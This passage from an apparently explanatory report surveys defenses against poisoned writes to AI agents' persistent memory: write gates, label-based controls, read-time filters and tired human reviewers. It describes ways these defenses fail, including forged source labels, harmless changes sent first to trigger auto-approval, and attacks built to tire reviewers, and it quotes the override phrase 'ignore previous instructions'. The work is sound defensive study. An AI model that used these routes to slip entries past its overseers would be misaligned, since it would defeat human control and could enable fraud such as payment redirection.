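The calculation treats rejection as a single event, which may understate R. If the supplier has closed its old account and the assistant keeps rejecting the new one, every later payment bounces too.

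### How well gates keep bad entries out

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a gate for agents that turn logs of their work into reusable lessons. GovMem groups similar observations into one candidate lesson and estimates how many of them are independent, discounting observations from agents that copied the same note or shared a prompt or tool. It then looks for counterevidence, checks where the lesson applies, and promotes the candidate to memory, rejects it, or sends it to a person.

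In synthetic tests, a rule that promoted whatever agents repeated often was wrong in 59.7% of its promotions. GovMem was wrong in 4.0% of its promotions, while still promoting 96% of the valid lessons and sending 15.1% of candidates to review. The tests favored GovMem because they consisted of the kinds of copied, outdated and misapplied claims it was built to detect.

Results were worse on 120 candidates from the group's own project records. People had labeled each one safe to store, unsafe or in need of review.

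| Rule | Promotions that were wrong | Valid lessons promoted automatically | Candidates sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope only | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Review everything that lacks independent support | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

GovMem made very few wrong promotions, but mainly because it promoted so few candidates. It sent 83 of the 120 to a person. The simpler rule in the third row sends every candidate without independent support to review and applies the source and scope check to the rest. It was about as safe and needed less review. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and present GovMem more as a diagnostic tool than as an efficient way to write memories.

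The group then took candidates from public logs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and picked 133 whose promotion would matter most. Two people labeled each one and resolved their disagreements. They rejected 114, left 19 for further review, and found none safe to promote automatically. The rejected candidates included all eleven that had passed an automatic verification check. The supposed verification was usually standard output from a testing program, a file listing, or the agent's own commentary on its debugging.

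The group chose these candidates because they were suspicious or borderline, so the zero does not describe agent logs in general. The reviewers agreed on only 58.6% of the labels before discussion. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or leave it for review, and the two reviewers never agreed that a candidate was safe.

Few of these failures seem to have involved a contradiction. Most of the bad candidates were useless, too specific or unsupported, so a gate that stopped only contradictions would have let many of them through.

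A review gate protects the store only if the agent cannot write to it some other way. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* presents a design, Mediated Write-Path, in which the agent's program has no permission to write and every proposed entry goes through a single gate that holds the credentials. When entries had correct source and type labels, the gate blocked all 150 attack attempts, which left no text, embedding or new version number in the store.

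The order of writing and review mattered. A comparison system with the same policy wrote each entry first and removed it if the gate rejected it. By then the store's version number had already changed, and tests showed that the rejected content had been readable until its removal.

Mediated Write-Path relies heavily on its labels. It still blocked at least 86.7% of the attacks that depended on them when 20% of the labels were randomly wrong, but the protection collapsed when an attacker forged the relevant labels. The gate also accepted every test entry that came from a plausible source and contained no suspicious keywords, so a false note about a phone call, written in plain business English, would probably pass.

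### What gates cost when there is no attack

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a gate's mistakes on ordinary text matter too. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defenses on five long, attack-free conversations, three times each, and measured what they blocked. None of the defenses compares new claims with stored ones, so the results are only indirect evidence about a check for contradictions.

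Two defenses never blocked anything. One searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The other was meant to block text that did not come from the user, but it could not have triggered because the conversations did not record where text came from. A third defense asked a language model whether each message was suspicious, and it blocked the same three messages in every run, 9 of 2,250 in total.

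The fourth gate worked at read time, asking the model whether to trust each memory a search returned. It dropped 2.2% of them, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason for dropping only 2. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but a previously correct answer became wrong in only 3 of those 26 cases.

None of the defenses had a detectable effect on accuracy, but the uncertainty was ±2.4 to ±4.6 percentage points, so a drop of a point or two could have gone unnoticed. The audit is a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, because a filter can regularly withhold good evidence while the agent finds enough elsewhere to answer. But an agent about to make a payment might not find the fact it needs anywhere else.

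Bhowmik suggests that the read-time filter did badly because it judged each memory in isolation, without the question or the message the memory came from. It also judged the same memory again whenever a search returned it, so one misjudgment could affect several answers. The obvious remedy is to show the filter the original message, but Bhowmik did not test this. A gate at write time usually has access to that message.

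All four defenses together increased the agent's token use by 4.5%. Delay is also manageable if the slow checks run in the background. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports that governance decisions take too little time to be worth removing, and that the way to speed up writes is to improve how the system saves data. Checks that call a language model are slower. In MEMOIR, an ordinary write takes about 7 milliseconds, but a round of merging with its judges takes nearly 3 seconds, so MEMOIR runs those rounds after every eight queries. An outdated entry stays active until the next round.

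### How people review conflicts

In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 12 participants two lists of 30 items each. One was a design document for a game set on Mars, and the other was an AI adviser's notes on a student's finances. Each participant added three new pieces of information to one list with the group's tool, SemanticCommit, and three to the other with ChatGPT Canvas, an ordinary AI document editor.

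SemanticCommit marks direct conflicts in red and possible ones in pink, with an explanation for each. In one demonstration, a student had just bought cryptocurrency, and the tool flagged a note that the student liked Warren Buffett's investment strategies. The note did not mention cryptocurrency, but Buffett is known for avoiding it.

Half the participants always checked for conflicts before changing anything, although the tool could also find and fix them in one step. They then mostly edited entries one at a time. With Canvas, people tended to ask for a rewrite of the whole document, and in eight cases Canvas changed the text so drastically that the researchers had them restore an earlier version.

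Tasks took longer with SemanticCommit, 5 minutes 41 seconds on average against 4 minutes 7 seconds, but participants did not report a significantly higher workload. Nine said the tool gave them more control. The study did not score whether the final lists were correct, so it shows how people prefer to review conflicts but not how well they resolve them. The participants also worked on short lists for a few minutes each, which is very different from clearing a queue every day.

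People in the pilot studies preferred too many warnings to too few, because they could dismiss a false alarm at a glance but considered a missed conflict catastrophic. The researchers therefore made the detector more sensitive. It found 1.6 times as many of the true conflicts as a model that read the whole list at once, but a correspondingly smaller share of its warnings were right.

The pilot users had reason to worry about missed conflicts. Five participants in the main study skipped parts of the document that SemanticCommit had not flagged. Canvas found no conflict in 18 cases, and in 9 of them the participant accepted the result without checking further. A reviewer seems unlikely to catch a contradiction the detector missed.

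### Tired reviewers

A detector that flags many possible contradictions works for someone editing one list, but it may tire a reviewer who has to check hundreds of writes. Most of the evidence for this comes from coding agents that ask permission to run commands, not from memory stores. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

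In a more telling test, which used planted dangerous commands, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, but a drop that large within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

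Such a reviewer changes the calculation for the supplier's account. If they approve 86.4% of false writes and never reject a true one, review costs 15 + 0.864 × 1,000 = 879 pounds, while rejecting every change costs 190. Review beats rejection only if the reviewer approves fewer than 17.5% of false writes. A clerk may well stay below that rate by phoning the supplier, but probably won't if they are clicking "approve" on their fiftieth prompt of the day.

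*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, they approved more and wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of this could be justified trust in agents that had done well, but reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. According to the paper, habit is the more likely explanation, since justified trust should raise approvals without reducing inspection.

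A review gate that requests more approvals can be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that prompts its reviewer five times with one that does so three hundred times, and argues that the second reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious action buried among routine ones. Reviewers also differ about which actions are dangerous. On 125 actions, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

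The most useful remedy is to ask for review less often, using the cost calculation to choose which updates need it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a similar proposal from Microsoft to send only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Memorywire's interface can start approving a type of write automatically after a reviewer has made the same decision several times. That saves work on preferences but would be a mistake for bank details, because an attacker could send several harmless changes first to trigger automatic approval. A reviewer who approves out of habit could also trigger it.

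Approval prompts can also give the reviewer more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The equivalent for memory would be a request to approve "update entry 212". A better request would show that the supplier's account changes from 4471 to 9038, that the only source is an outside email, and that a £20,000 payment is due on Friday. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends also showing whether an action can be undone.

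A program should assemble this summary from the store, because the same email may have misled the agent. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work on anticipated attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that organizations rotate reviewers between tasks, keep approval away from people who benefit from it, and drop targets that reward volume. It also proposes tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, because a steady decline may mean that reviewers have stopped checking its work.

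### While a write is on hold

While an update is held for review, the agent has an old entry it has reason to doubt and a new one it has not accepted. It can often keep using the old entry in the meantime, for example when the dispute is over a colleague's job title.

For some entries, acting on the old value is more dangerous than acting on the new one. If an email reports that a user has developed a nut allergy, the assistant should avoid nuts while it waits for confirmation. If a message says that Alice has lost her admin clearance, it should refuse her admin requests until someone has checked. A sensible default is to choose the action that would do the least harm whichever entry turns out to be true, which for the supplier's account means paying neither number.

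The gate can limit disruption by holding only the actions that depend on the disputed fact. The assistant can still receive the supplier's invoices, answer questions about deliveries and pay everyone else.

The held claim must also stay out of the agent's reasoning, which is harder than keeping it out of the store because the email is still in the context window when the gate decides. In the tests of Mediated Write-Path, rejected content always reached the agent's next turn until the designers fed the gate's verdict back into the agent's loop, after which it never did. For a held write, the agent needs to know that the claim exists and that it must not act on it. Otherwise, it might propose the same write again or use the number from the email.

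*Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) separates these two kinds of storage. One gate controls whether an observation may enter memory, and a second checks whether there is enough evidence to turn it into a lasting belief. The assistant could then store "An email of 3 March gave the supplier's account as ending in 9038" immediately and decide later what to believe about the account. Until then, it should also mark any note it writes that relies on 9038 as unconfirmed, so that it can withdraw the note if the email proves to be forged.

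Holds also need a deadline, which can be the date of the next action that depends on the fact. If the supplier's invoice is due in thirty days, the clerk has thirty days to call, and the hold incurs no late fee before then. If nobody answers by the deadline, the gate should not accept the write, because a thief would then only have to wait. The assistant should keep the payment on hold and alert someone else, since a late fee of 200 pounds is a much smaller loss than 20,000.

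Further messages about the same claim should be added to the existing hold, so that nine forwarded copies of the email about 9038 produce one review request for the clerk instead of nine.
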